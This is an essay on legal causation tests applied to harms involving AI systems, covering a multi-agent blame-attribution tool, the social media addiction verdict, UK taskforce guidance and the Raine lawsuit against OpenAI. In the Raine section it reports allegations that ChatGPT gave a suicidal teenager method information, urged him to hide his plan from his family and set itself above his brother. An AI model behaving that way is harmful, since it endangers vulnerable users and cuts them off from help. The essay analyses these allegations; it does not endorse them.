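Most causes work through intermediate steps, so Beckers also counts something as a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes connects it to the harm. This creates a new difficulty, which *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) illustrates with two snipers. A medical version might involve two drug pumps that a nurse has wrongly set to give a lethal dose. The main pump's AI safety check correctly blocks the dose. The backup pump has no such check, detects that the patient has received nothing, and delivers the dose. Blocking the first dose triggered the backup pump, which killed the patient, so the safety check's correct action counts as a cause of death.

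To avoid this result, Beckers proposes a counterfactual version of the test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different. If the same harm would still have occurred by the same route, or by part of it, the supposed cause does not count. Had the main pump delivered its dose, the patient would have died without the extra step through the backup pump. That route is part of the actual one, so the main pump's refusal is not a cause.

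Now suppose the main pump had no safety check and delivered the lethal dose itself. If it had not, the backup pump would have killed the patient through a process with an additional step. The main pump's dose therefore counts as a cause, even though the patient would have died anyway. In the hospital example, the counterfactual version gives the same answer as the original NESS test.

Somebody still has to choose the variables, since no formula can. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because many disagreements about causation are really about which model fits the facts, and it is better to have them openly.

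The choice matters most when two things were both missing. In the Alabama case about the hired car, stopping required working brakes and a driver who pressed the pedal, but the brakes didn't work and the driver didn't press the pedal. Beckers notes that in a case with this structure, each absence passes the NESS test. The rental company and the driver would both be causes, which seems right.

But *Barnett*, the case of the poisoned watchman, has the same structure. To survive, he needed a doctor to admit him and an antidote to arrive in time, and he had neither. If the model includes both as variables, the hospital's failure to treat him is a cause of his death, which contradicts the judgment. If the model instead treats the lack of a timely antidote as a fixed background fact, the arsenic was enough to kill him and the hospital's failure is not a cause.

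This is a serious weakness, because the choice of background can decide the case before anyone applies the test. A court could treat other people's wrongs as variables and everything else as background. That would preserve *Barnett*, but it would also clear the railway in *Anderson* if the other fire had been started by lightning, a result that section 27 rejects. The NESS test is therefore more convincing for two active causes that combine than for precautions that would have failed anyway. Many complaints about AI systems concern precautions of this kind, such as a warning that the user would have ignored.

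### How much did each cause matter?

The NESS test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a score, the degree of responsibility, for how close a cause came to being decisive. The score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the harm depend on that cause. Something that was not a cause scores 0.

Halpern illustrates this with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the 6 supporters is decisive and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

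On the ward, we have to correct one other failure before the missed alert becomes decisive, so k is 1 and the missed alert scores 1/2. The short staffing and the faulty procedure also score 1/2 each, which brings the total to 1.5. With only two failures, each would score 1 and the total would be 2. The scores are therefore not shares of the damage, and a judge who wants to divide the damages needs another method.

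The score does help with very small contributions. If we count the emergency calls individually, we would have to remove 100 other calls before the assistant's 3 became decisive, so those 3 score 1/101.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the possibilities that a person could not rule out. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern adds that what a person should have known may matter more in law.

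Beckers (2023) prefers a score based mainly on how much an action raised the probability of the harm, given what the agent believed at the time. In the ward example, a developer who knew that both the staffing and the procedure were bad would score lower than one who expected only one of these problems, because the first would have expected the harm even without the AI. The lower score makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, but a liability rule based on it would favour developers who sell carelessly made products to bad hospitals.

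### An automated test for groups of AI agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents software that applies these ideas when several AI agents or robots cause harm together. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

After an accident, the investigator specifies the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita discards any command whose effects never reached that outcome, to handle preemption. It then scores the remaining commands by their degree of responsibility, and also scores failures to send a required command. Finally, it reruns the incident without each supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

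Du and Chen prove that this method finds the same causes as the NESS test, as long as adding a fault can never prevent the harm. The ward meets this condition, and the method would assign 1/2 to each of the ward's three failures. Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke one of its registered duties.

In one experiment, Du and Chen introduced faults into a system in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked together on school mathematics problems. In 138 of the 145 resulting failures, a solver and the aggregator were both causes. Du and Chen measured error as the sum of the differences between the reported scores and the correct ones. A language model that named a single cause had an error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not see the right answers.

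This comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen calculated the correct scores from the same theory of responsibility that the software uses. Audita's lead also came from its check for broken duties, not from the causal part. Without that check, its error rose to 0.408, the same as for an existing method that changes one step at a time. A method that divides credit using Shapley values, a formula from game theory, had a lower error of 0.223.

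Du and Chen also simulated more than 1,000 incidents in a robot facility, using patterns from 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors in the main tests, including those with two sufficient causes. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

Another test shows why causation alone should not establish fault. In 600 incidents, a malicious agent arranged events so that an agent following all its rules became a genuine cause of the harm. Audita gave the innocent agent the maximum causal score of 1 every time, but never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

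The method depends heavily on being able to rerun the incident exactly. This is possible with fixed software and a simulator, but Audita can provide only statistical evidence when a company's hosted model gives varying answers, and nobody can rerun a human decision, such as one made by a tired nurse. On 184 ordinary logs that Du and Chen could not rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models. The calculation also slows as the number of interacting candidate causes grows, taking about a second for 8 and a minute for 14.

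Audita cannot detect influence that passes outside its record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, the software missed some of the responsibility but assigned none wrongly. They have not yet tested it on physical robots. It also requires a harm that occurs at a definite moment, so it could analyse a warehouse collision but not an illness that worsens over months of conversations with a chatbot.

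## Substantial factor and material contribution

Juries apply the judge's instructions rather than the NESS test. In a California negligence trial, the judge usually reads jurors a short definition from the state's standard civil instructions (CACI). *CACI No. 430. Causation* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would say helped to bring about the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

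When a harm had several causes, the judge can add the jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025). A negligent defendant then cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. The other causes may be innocent or wrongful, as under the but-for test.

Neither instruction lowers the standard of proof, so the hospital patient with a 6 in 16 chance that the triage tool harmed her would lose in California too.

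The word "substantial" has also led to disputes over how small a cause can be and still count. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California said that a force with only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part in a harm is not a substantial factor. It also complained that some defendants abused the word by arguing that their share of an injury was too small to count, even though they were plainly but-for causes of it. The court later held that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it does cause harm.

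Suppose the emergency telephone line that fails above 1,000 calls an hour receives 998 calls from the public in one hour and 3 that an AI assistant dials by mistake. Without those 3 calls the line would not have failed, so on the court's reasoning they are a substantial factor. But a juror who has heard only the standard definition might well dismiss 3 calls in 1,001 as trivial.

### The optional last sentence

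CACI 430 ends with a bracketed sentence that the judge can read or omit. It states the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The Judicial Council of California says the rest of the definition already includes this test and the sentence only makes it explicit, but jurors who don't hear the sentence are unlikely to realize that.

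In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver broke her ankles in a collision and blamed a defect in her car. General Motors had evidence that the crash was violent enough to break her ankles even without the defect. The Supreme Court of California held that, if this was true, the defect was not a substantial factor, and that the trial judge had erred by not telling the jury so. It upheld the verdict, however, because it did not think the error had changed the result.

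A claim that driver-assistance software made a crash worse would raise the same issue. If a working system would have slowed the car by only two miles an hour, the driver might have had the same injuries. The software's failure would then have contributed to the speed of the impact but not to the harm.

The judge should leave the sentence out when several independent causes operated at once and each was enough to produce the harm. Otherwise the jury would have to clear both people who started the merging fires. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2017), a case about carcinogens in cigarettes, a California appeals court extended this exception to harms with more than two causes, where some combinations would have been enough. The ward with three failures, any two of which would have harmed the patient, fits this description. Claims over cancer from asbestos have their own instruction,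 because doctors cannot tell which company's fibres caused the disease.

The judge has to choose the instruction before the jury deliberates, but the right choice depends on whether each cause was enough by itself to produce the harm, which the parties may dispute. If the judge wrongly omits the sentence, jurors may hold a company liable for conduct that made no difference, while wrongly including it may let everyone responsible escape liability. One solution would be to tell jurors about both possibilities and let them decide which one fits the facts.

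### Why California chose the test, and why others dropped it

California replaced the older instruction mainly because jurors had misunderstood it. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake on an outing with another family. The jury found that family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The instruction defined a proximate cause as one which, in natural and continuous sequence, produces the injury and without which the injury would not have occurred.

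The Supreme Court of California told judges to stop using that instruction. It cited a study in which 23% of participants took "proximate cause" to mean "approximate cause", "estimated cause" or something they had made up. The court also feared jurors would look for the cause nearest to the death in time or place. It considered "substantial factor" easier to understand and thought the phrase covered everything the but-for test did.

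That is a strong argument against the words "proximate cause" but a weaker one for "substantial factor", because jurors would have understood a plain question about whether the boy would have lived if the family had been careful.

Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, sets out the case against the substantial factor test. He traces the phrase "substantial factor" to an article by the law professor Jeremiah Smith in the *Harvard Law Review* in the early 1910s. Smith wanted a new way to limit the scope of liability, meaning which consequences a wrongdoer is liable for, and he accepted the but-for test for factual cause. Courts later used his phrase to decide factual cause too, and Massachusetts courts came to use it in almost any case with several causes or several defendants.

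Weigand fears that jurors who hear only the phrase "substantial factor" will hold a defendant liable even if the defendant's conduct was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it. He quotes the torts scholar Dan Dobbs, who called the test more of an incantation than a test. Weigand argues that people who do useful things deserve as much protection as people who suffer injuries, so a court should not make someone pay for a loss they did not cause.

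In reply, supporters of the looser test can cite the law professor Leon Green, who argued that the but-for test distracts jurors from what happened and makes them speculate about what might have happened. Weigand rightly answers that a court judging past events cannot avoid such speculation. Jurors who decide that an app "contributed" to a user's depression presumably have some idea of how the user would have been without the app, and the but-for test at least makes them discuss that idea.

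The third Restatement of Torts dropped the phrase "substantial factor" because its drafters thought it confusing and open to misuse. The highest court of Massachusetts largely followed in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a medical malpractice case. It held that judges should use the but-for test in most negligence cases, including those with several possible causes. It kept an exception for harms with more than one sufficient cause, and did not decide which test should apply to claims over toxic substances.

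Weigand would restrict liability further. He also objects to the Restatement's comment f, which treats each of the three people leaning on the car as a cause. But without a rule like this, all three could escape liability. He suggests that courts could handle unusual cases through ideas of joint or concurrent activity, but this works less well for a hospital and a software developer who never acted together.

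### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial-factor test to the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman whose problems had many possible causes. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long".

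The plaintiff blamed the design of the apps, including their endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. According to *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (Yuan, 2026), she argued that these features had addicted her and that the addiction had worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Because recommendation algorithms choose much of what such feeds show, this is the closest jury verdict so far to a decision about an AI system that worsened an existing illness.

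Meta and YouTube replied that her problems came mainly from her parents' divorce, verbal abuse and conflict in the family, difficulties at school and struggles with other people. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

Most of this did not rebut her claim, since other causes do not excuse a negligent company. A therapist who blames a patient's depression on her home life might still agree that she would have been less depressed if she had used Instagram less. The companies needed to persuade the jury that she would have been just as ill if the apps had been safer, and a turbulent home is only indirect evidence of that.

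YouTube also argued that Kaley had spent little time on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. By its figures, she had watched Shorts for an average of about one minute a day since it launched in 2020. This is useful evidence against the claim that Shorts harmed her, but it is less useful for assessing YouTube's effect on her childhood, because she was already about 14 when Shorts launched and had used YouTube for some eight years.

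### What the jury decided

The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube contains seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them. The first two dealt with design:

1. Was YouTube negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other five dealt with warnings. The jurors found that YouTube knew, or should have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. They also found that YouTube failed to give an adequate warning, that a reasonable company would have given one, and that this failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.

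The last answer is harder to justify than the others, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and a six-year-old will not. The jury presumably thought that a parent would have acted on it, or that Kaley would have when she was older.

The form does not define "substantial factor". Neither the form nor the reports by Yuan and by Huamani and Ortutay show whether the judge read the jury the optional last sentence of CACI 430. If she did, the verdict means that at least some of Kaley's harm would not have occurred without the companies' negligence. If she did not, jurors could have answered yes even if they believed Kaley would have been just as ill without it.

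The sentence may have mattered less than this suggests, because the questions referred only to "harm". Jurors could find harm if negligence had made her depression worse, even if the apps had not started it. The additional depression would by definition not have occurred without that negligence. Addiction to the apps could also count as a harm. Her parents' divorce may have made her more vulnerable to addiction, but she could not have become addicted to Instagram if it had not existed.

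After nine days of deliberation, ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley, one more than California requires in a civil case. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Courts use separate rules to divide damages, because finding that both companies were substantial factors does not establish a 70/30 split.

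### The judge's ruling and the later trials

The jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The correct baseline was therefore the same videos and photographs on a platform with safer features. This comparison is difficult because an endless feed of dull videos would probably not keep anyone watching for long.

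In June 2026 the companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused Kaley's harms, including addiction, "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports her view that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices.

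These findings separate the effect of the design from the effect of the content, but they do not measure how much of Kaley's illness came from her family. Design and content can also both cause the same harm. If an endless feed kept her looking at pictures that made her hate her body, the harm would not have happened without both the feed and the pictures, so proving that the feed was a cause does not rule out the pictures as another.

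Both companies filed notices of appeal in July 2026 and will submit their arguments later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta has said it expects to win because the claim tried to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. An appeals court that agreed could overturn the verdict without ruling on causation.

Thousands of similar claims are pending. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors in the next group of trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. This evidence is relevant to what would have happened without the apps. It could also lead jurors to treat the violence as the "real" cause without considering whether the apps were also a cause, which CACI 431 does not allow.

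No second jury has resolved the matter. In November 2026, during jury selection for the next Los Angeles trial, Meta settled, leaving Snap, which makes Snapchat, as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap then settled with two plaintiffs, ending the trial before it had properly begun (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Juries will face similar questions in lawsuits over chatbots.

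### How people blame machines

Because the test relies on what a reasonable person would consider a contribution, it matters whether people judge machines and humans alike. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied a related question in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked people how to allocate blame for hypothetical accidents in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. In some versions, one driver was human and the other was a machine.

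When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient toward faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving the standards to the courts.

This would hurt plaintiffs in cases over AI systems that amplify human failures, since those cases nearly always involve a human mistake too. But blame is not the same as causation. A participant could think the car's software helped kill the pedestrian and still find it odd to blame software. Real jurors also hear weeks of evidence, discuss it, and judge a company rather than a machine. The jury in Kaley's case was not noticeably lenient towards the companies.

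### Material contribution in English law

English judges start from the but-for test in negligence claims. Where that test fails, they sometimes accept proof that the defendant's wrong made a material contribution to the harm, meaning one that was more than negligible.

The doctrine began with an industrial disease case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing in silica dust at work. Most of the dust came from a hammer, which was not the employer's fault. The rest came from grinders whose dust-extraction system the employer had failed to keep clear. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the employer liable because the dust from the grinders had materially contributed to the disease.

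*Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) applied similar reasoning to medical care. A hospital patient became so weak that she choked on her own vomit and suffered brain damage. Her weakness came partly from negligent care and partly from pancreatitis, which was nobody's fault. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Watery rights and wrongs* (2016), the Court of Appeal's rule is that the but-for test is modified when medical science can establish that negligence made a more than negligible contribution to the harm, but cannot establish that the harm would have been avoided without it.

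The Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from some overseas territories, later said that *Bailey* needed no special rule. If the patient's total weakness caused her to choke, and the negligence was a necessary part of that weakness, the ordinary but-for test was enough. The standard example of the doctrine may therefore not be an exception to that test.

Judges have also disagreed about which injuries the doctrine covers. Some diseases, such as deafness from noise, get worse with each additional exposure. Others are indivisible, meaning that the total exposure does not affect how severe the disease is once a person has it, according to the law reports publisher ICLR. In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), a man with Parkinson's disease blamed a solvent he had worked with. The Court of Appeal accepted that the doctrine can apply to an indivisible disease, but he lost because the causes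 of Parkinson's are too uncertain to show that the solvent had contributed to his.

The claimants in a case about Covid-19 in care homes faced the same obstacle. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that they could not show that virus particles for which the defendants were to blame had contributed to the infections. The doctrine relaxes the requirement that a contribution be necessary, but the claimant must still prove a contribution.

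It would therefore not help the hospital's 16 patients, whose figures show only that the triage tool raised the group's risk. English law treats increased risk alone as enough to establish causation only under a narrow exception named after the asbestos case *Fairchild*.

The Court of Appeal has also tried to stop lawyers from using material contribution as an easier substitute for the but-for test. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) describes the court's decision, on a claim of psychiatric negligence after a suicide, as a check on "mission creep". A court should try the but-for test first and turn to material contribution only if that test cannot give an answer. A family suing in England over a suicide they blame on a chatbot should expect the court to take the tests in the same order.

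### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers the ordinary but-for test generally flexible enough for harm caused by AI. In many cases, a tool's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. For example, if an accountant carelessly sends a client the wrong AI-generated tax return, it is clear why the client paid too much even without understanding the model.

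Causation is difficult to prove when a system is so opaque that nobody can establish what it would have done otherwise. According to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers this no worse than the difficulties courts face in other fields. Experts might fill some of the gaps by changing the prompts and observing how the output changes.

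The Taskforce added its discussion of material contribution after a public consultation on a draft. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that material contribution requires that several parties each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, and that no individual contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this approach could not apply to harm caused by AI.

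*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds the condition that the damage would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' combined actions. The ward with three failures meets all of these conditions, provided that each failure was negligent and that different parties committed them.

The Taskforce relies partly on a recent Supreme Court decision that endorsed material contribution as a general principle. Neither Mishcon de Reya nor Mills & Reeve names the case, but it may be *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), a pandemic insurance dispute. The court in *Arch* imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, but the court thought it appropriate to call each one a cause. *Arch* would be useful support, although it concerned contract interpretation, not negligence.

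As Mandagere describes it, the principle applies only where there are multiple wrongdoers. This is narrower than the older cases, since *Bonnington* involved one wrongdoer and dust that was no one's fault, and *Bailey* involved an illness that was no one's fault. The difference matters for AI systems that worsen existing problems. If the other causes must be wrongful, a patient could rely on the principle when a faulty monitoring system combined with two negligent hospital practices, but not when it combined with two natural complications of her illness. The statement does not bind any court, and a judge could follow *Bailey* instead.

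### Two waste plants and a river

The Taskforce illustrates the principle with a hypothetical example of two waste plants on a river, described in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). One plant has only human workers and the other uses an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste, and together they take the pollution above a threshold.

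As described, this case does not clearly need the doctrine. Suppose fish die once the river contains 100 units of waste. The table shows four versions of the facts.

| Waste already in the river | Waste from each plant | Total | Total without the AI-run plant | Is the AI-run plant a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 120 | 60 | Yes |
| 0 | 120 | 240 | 120 | No |
| 50 | 60 | 170 | 110 | No |
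| 110 | 60 | 230 | 170 | No |

The first row is the most natural reading. Neither plant could have killed the fish alone, so both discharges were necessary and each plant is a but-for cause. A fish farmer could sue either plant under the ordinary test.

In the second row, each plant's discharge would have killed the fish by itself. The but-for test fails, as it does with two fires, but this case does not meet the condition that each contribution be insufficient on its own. A court would probably still hold both plants liable, since it would be strange to let a polluter escape liability by discharging more.

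The third row comes closest to the doctrine. The river would have stayed below the threshold if neither plant had discharged waste, but removing only one discharge would not have saved the fish. But each plant's waste was enough when added to the 50 units already present, so calling it "sufficient" depends on treating those 50 units as background. A cleaner example would be three plants that each discharge 60 units into a clean river. Any two would kill the fish, and no single plant would be necessary or sufficient.

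In the last row, the fish would have died even without the two plants, so the doctrine does not apply. The farmer would have to prove some additional harm, such as a longer wait before he could restock the river.

These answers would all be the same if people ran both plants, which supports the Taskforce's view that existing rules can handle such a case. But the example assumes that the AI-run plant was negligent and that the amount of waste it released is known. A farmer with a real claim would have to prove both the negligence and the amount, which might be harder than doing the arithmetic.

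## When the person harmed was already at risk: the chatbot lawsuits

Many of the people in chatbot lawsuits were ill or suicidal before the disputed conversations. Courts have two easily confused rules for compensating such people. Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant must pay for the whole injury, even if a healthier person would barely have been hurt. A defendant who makes an existing condition worse pays only for the worsening under the aggravation rule.

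California's jury instruction on unusually susceptible plaintiffs, CACI 3928, requires jurors to compensate the plaintiff for all the harm the defendant's wrongful conduct caused, even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury. CACI 3927 covers aggravation of an existing condition. Jurors award nothing for the condition the plaintiff already had, but they must compensate the plaintiff if the defendant made it worse.

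Both rules can apply to the same person. Suppose a man with depression misses two days of work a month, and after long conversations with a carelessly designed chatbot he misses ten. Under the aggravation rule, the company does not pay for the two days he was already missing, but under the thin-skull rule it does pay for the other eight, even though a healthy user would have missed none. If his depression was already getting worse and he would have been missing six days a month by the following year anyway, the company pays for only four days a month from then on.

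The judge in the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962) applied both ideas. Molten metal burned a worker's lip, the burn set off cancer in tissue that was already premalignant, and he died. His employer had to pay for the death, although nobody could have expected a small burn to kill him. But the judge reduced the damages because the man might have developed cancer without the burn.

Neither rule helps a plaintiff prove causation. A thin skull explains why a small blow did great damage, but the plaintiff still has to show that the blow happened and caused the damage, which is the main dispute in the chatbot cases.

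### Two accounts of Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers describe a boy who started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and hoped to go to medical school. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety, and said that knowing he could end his life calmed him. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts, when a person might have urged him to get help.

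They allege that ChatGPT began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from an attempt, and ChatGPT continued the conversation. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show. Five days before he died, it offered to draft a suicide note.

In the alleged exchange that matters most for causation, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him, but ChatGPT urged him not to.

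The lawyers blame OpenAI's decisions. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to keep such conversations going, five days before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. The lawyers say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

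Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the family's lawyers, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second figure does not measure how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide, because it could include messages urging him to call a crisis line.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, the company's answer to the lawsuit cites messages in which Adam said he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The company also says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam also wrote that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

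The company also argues that Adam broke its terms of service. Futurism quotes a passage attributing the harm, "in whole or in part", to his misuse of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint included only "selective portions" of the chats.

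Much of this could be true at once, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and still, in other messages, make that person more likely to die.

### Applying the tests to Raine

To apply the but-for test, a court would compare what happened with what would have happened if the same chatbot had lacked the alleged fault. The family's lawyers propose the old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm as the baseline. OpenAI could reply that refusing to talk to a distressed teenager might have left him more alone, and that a careful company would have kept the conversation going. But even that company would presumably have removed any reply that urged him to hide his plan. The family can argue that if that reply alone had been corrected, he would have left the evidence where someone could find it, and whoever found it would have stepped in.

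The family's complaint about the February 2025 change fits the dates less well. By their account, ChatGPT was already giving Adam information about methods in January, so the later change cannot have caused those replies. It might have contributed to what followed, but the rise in his messages could also have been a sign that he was getting worse for other reasons.

Both sides can use Adam's years of suicidal thoughts, which show that he was in danger before he used ChatGPT but had survived those years without it. His parents have to prove only that he probably would not have died when he did if OpenAI had not acted wrongfully. The damages could be lower if he would have stayed at high risk, because California jurors consider a dead person's health when they estimate how long he would have lived.

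The 100 referrals are weaker evidence on causation than they appear, because a corrected chatbot would have made the same referrals without the encouraging replies. They are more useful to OpenAI as evidence that it took some care. They would also be a good answer if the complaint were only that ChatGPT should have referred him once more, because he had apparently not acted on the others.

The NESS test supports the family's claim if several pressures combined to cause Adam's death. Suppose he faced illness, isolation and ChatGPT's replies, and any two of them would have led to his death that day. Then the replies were a cause, even though he would have died without them. If his illness alone was enough, and the replies only accompanied it, they were not a cause. The test is hard to apply here, as it is to any claim about a chatbot's effect on an unwell user, because nobody can say how much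 pressure is enough to lead to a death.

OpenAI might also argue that Adam would have found similar replies on another website or chatbot. If the evidence supported it, this would be a real defence under the but-for test. It is much weaker under the NESS test, because a source he never used was not part of what happened.

The family's account would easily satisfy California's substantial-factor test. If ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal boy for months and helped him hide his plan from his family, few jurors would call its contribution remote or trivial. On OpenAI's account, the replies might look minor beside years of illness, but under CACI 431 a negligent company cannot avoid responsibility just because illness was also a substantial factor. OpenAI would therefore want the judge to read the optional last sentence of CACI 430, which would require jurors to decide whether Adam would have died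 anyway. The family could object that the sentence should not be read when several causes were each enough to cause the death, but they would then have to argue that his illness might have killed him by itself.

The result depends less on the choice of test than on a few disputed facts.

| Disputed fact | Answer that helps the Raines | Answer that helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's condition before September 2024 | He had suicidal thoughts but was not close to acting on them | He was already close to acting on them |
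| What he would have done if ChatGPT had not urged him to hide his plan | He would have let his family find out, and they would have stepped in | He would have hidden it anyway |
| What the rest of the chats contain | Encouragement over several months | Steady efforts to get him help, with a few bad replies |
| What he would have done if ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide | He would have talked to a person | He would have gone elsewhere online, or to nobody |

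The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, and they may contain a good deal about how Adam felt before he used it. Because they cannot show what he would have done after a different reply, the jury will have to infer that from how he behaved at other times, such as whether he showed his family other signs of distress when ChatGPT had not discouraged him.

### Does a suicide break the causal chain?

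Even if ChatGPT's replies were a factual cause, OpenAI can argue that Adam's death falls outside the scope of its liability. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability, because they saw it as a deliberate choice. They have since made several exceptions.

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant can be liable for a suicide if their negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. If the person understood the act and could have controlled it, the suicide breaks the chain of causation. The court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious mental distress, who can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the person could have resisted.

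Under this rule, Adam's months of planning with a chatbot could both help and hurt the Raines' case. The planning is strong evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death, but OpenAI can cite it as evidence that he did not act on an uncontrollable impulse. OpenAI can also point to his earlier suicidal thoughts and say that it did not cause the illness behind any such impulse. The family can reasonably reply, under the thin-skull rule, that if ChatGPT turned an illness he could live with into one he could not control, it should not matter that a healthier boy would have been safe.

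Courts also make an exception for people in someone else's care. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital over the suicide of a patient admitted after an earlier attempt. The hospital had undertaken to prevent another attempt, so excusing it because one occurred would make little sense.

The same court refused to extend this duty to clergy in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A 24-year-old man killed himself after pastors at his church counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is more like a pastor than a hospital, since it cannot admit or confine anyone. But the parents in *Nally* complained mainly about a failure to get help, while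 the Raines also allege that ChatGPT made things worse. A person with no duty to rescue someone still has a duty not to harm him.

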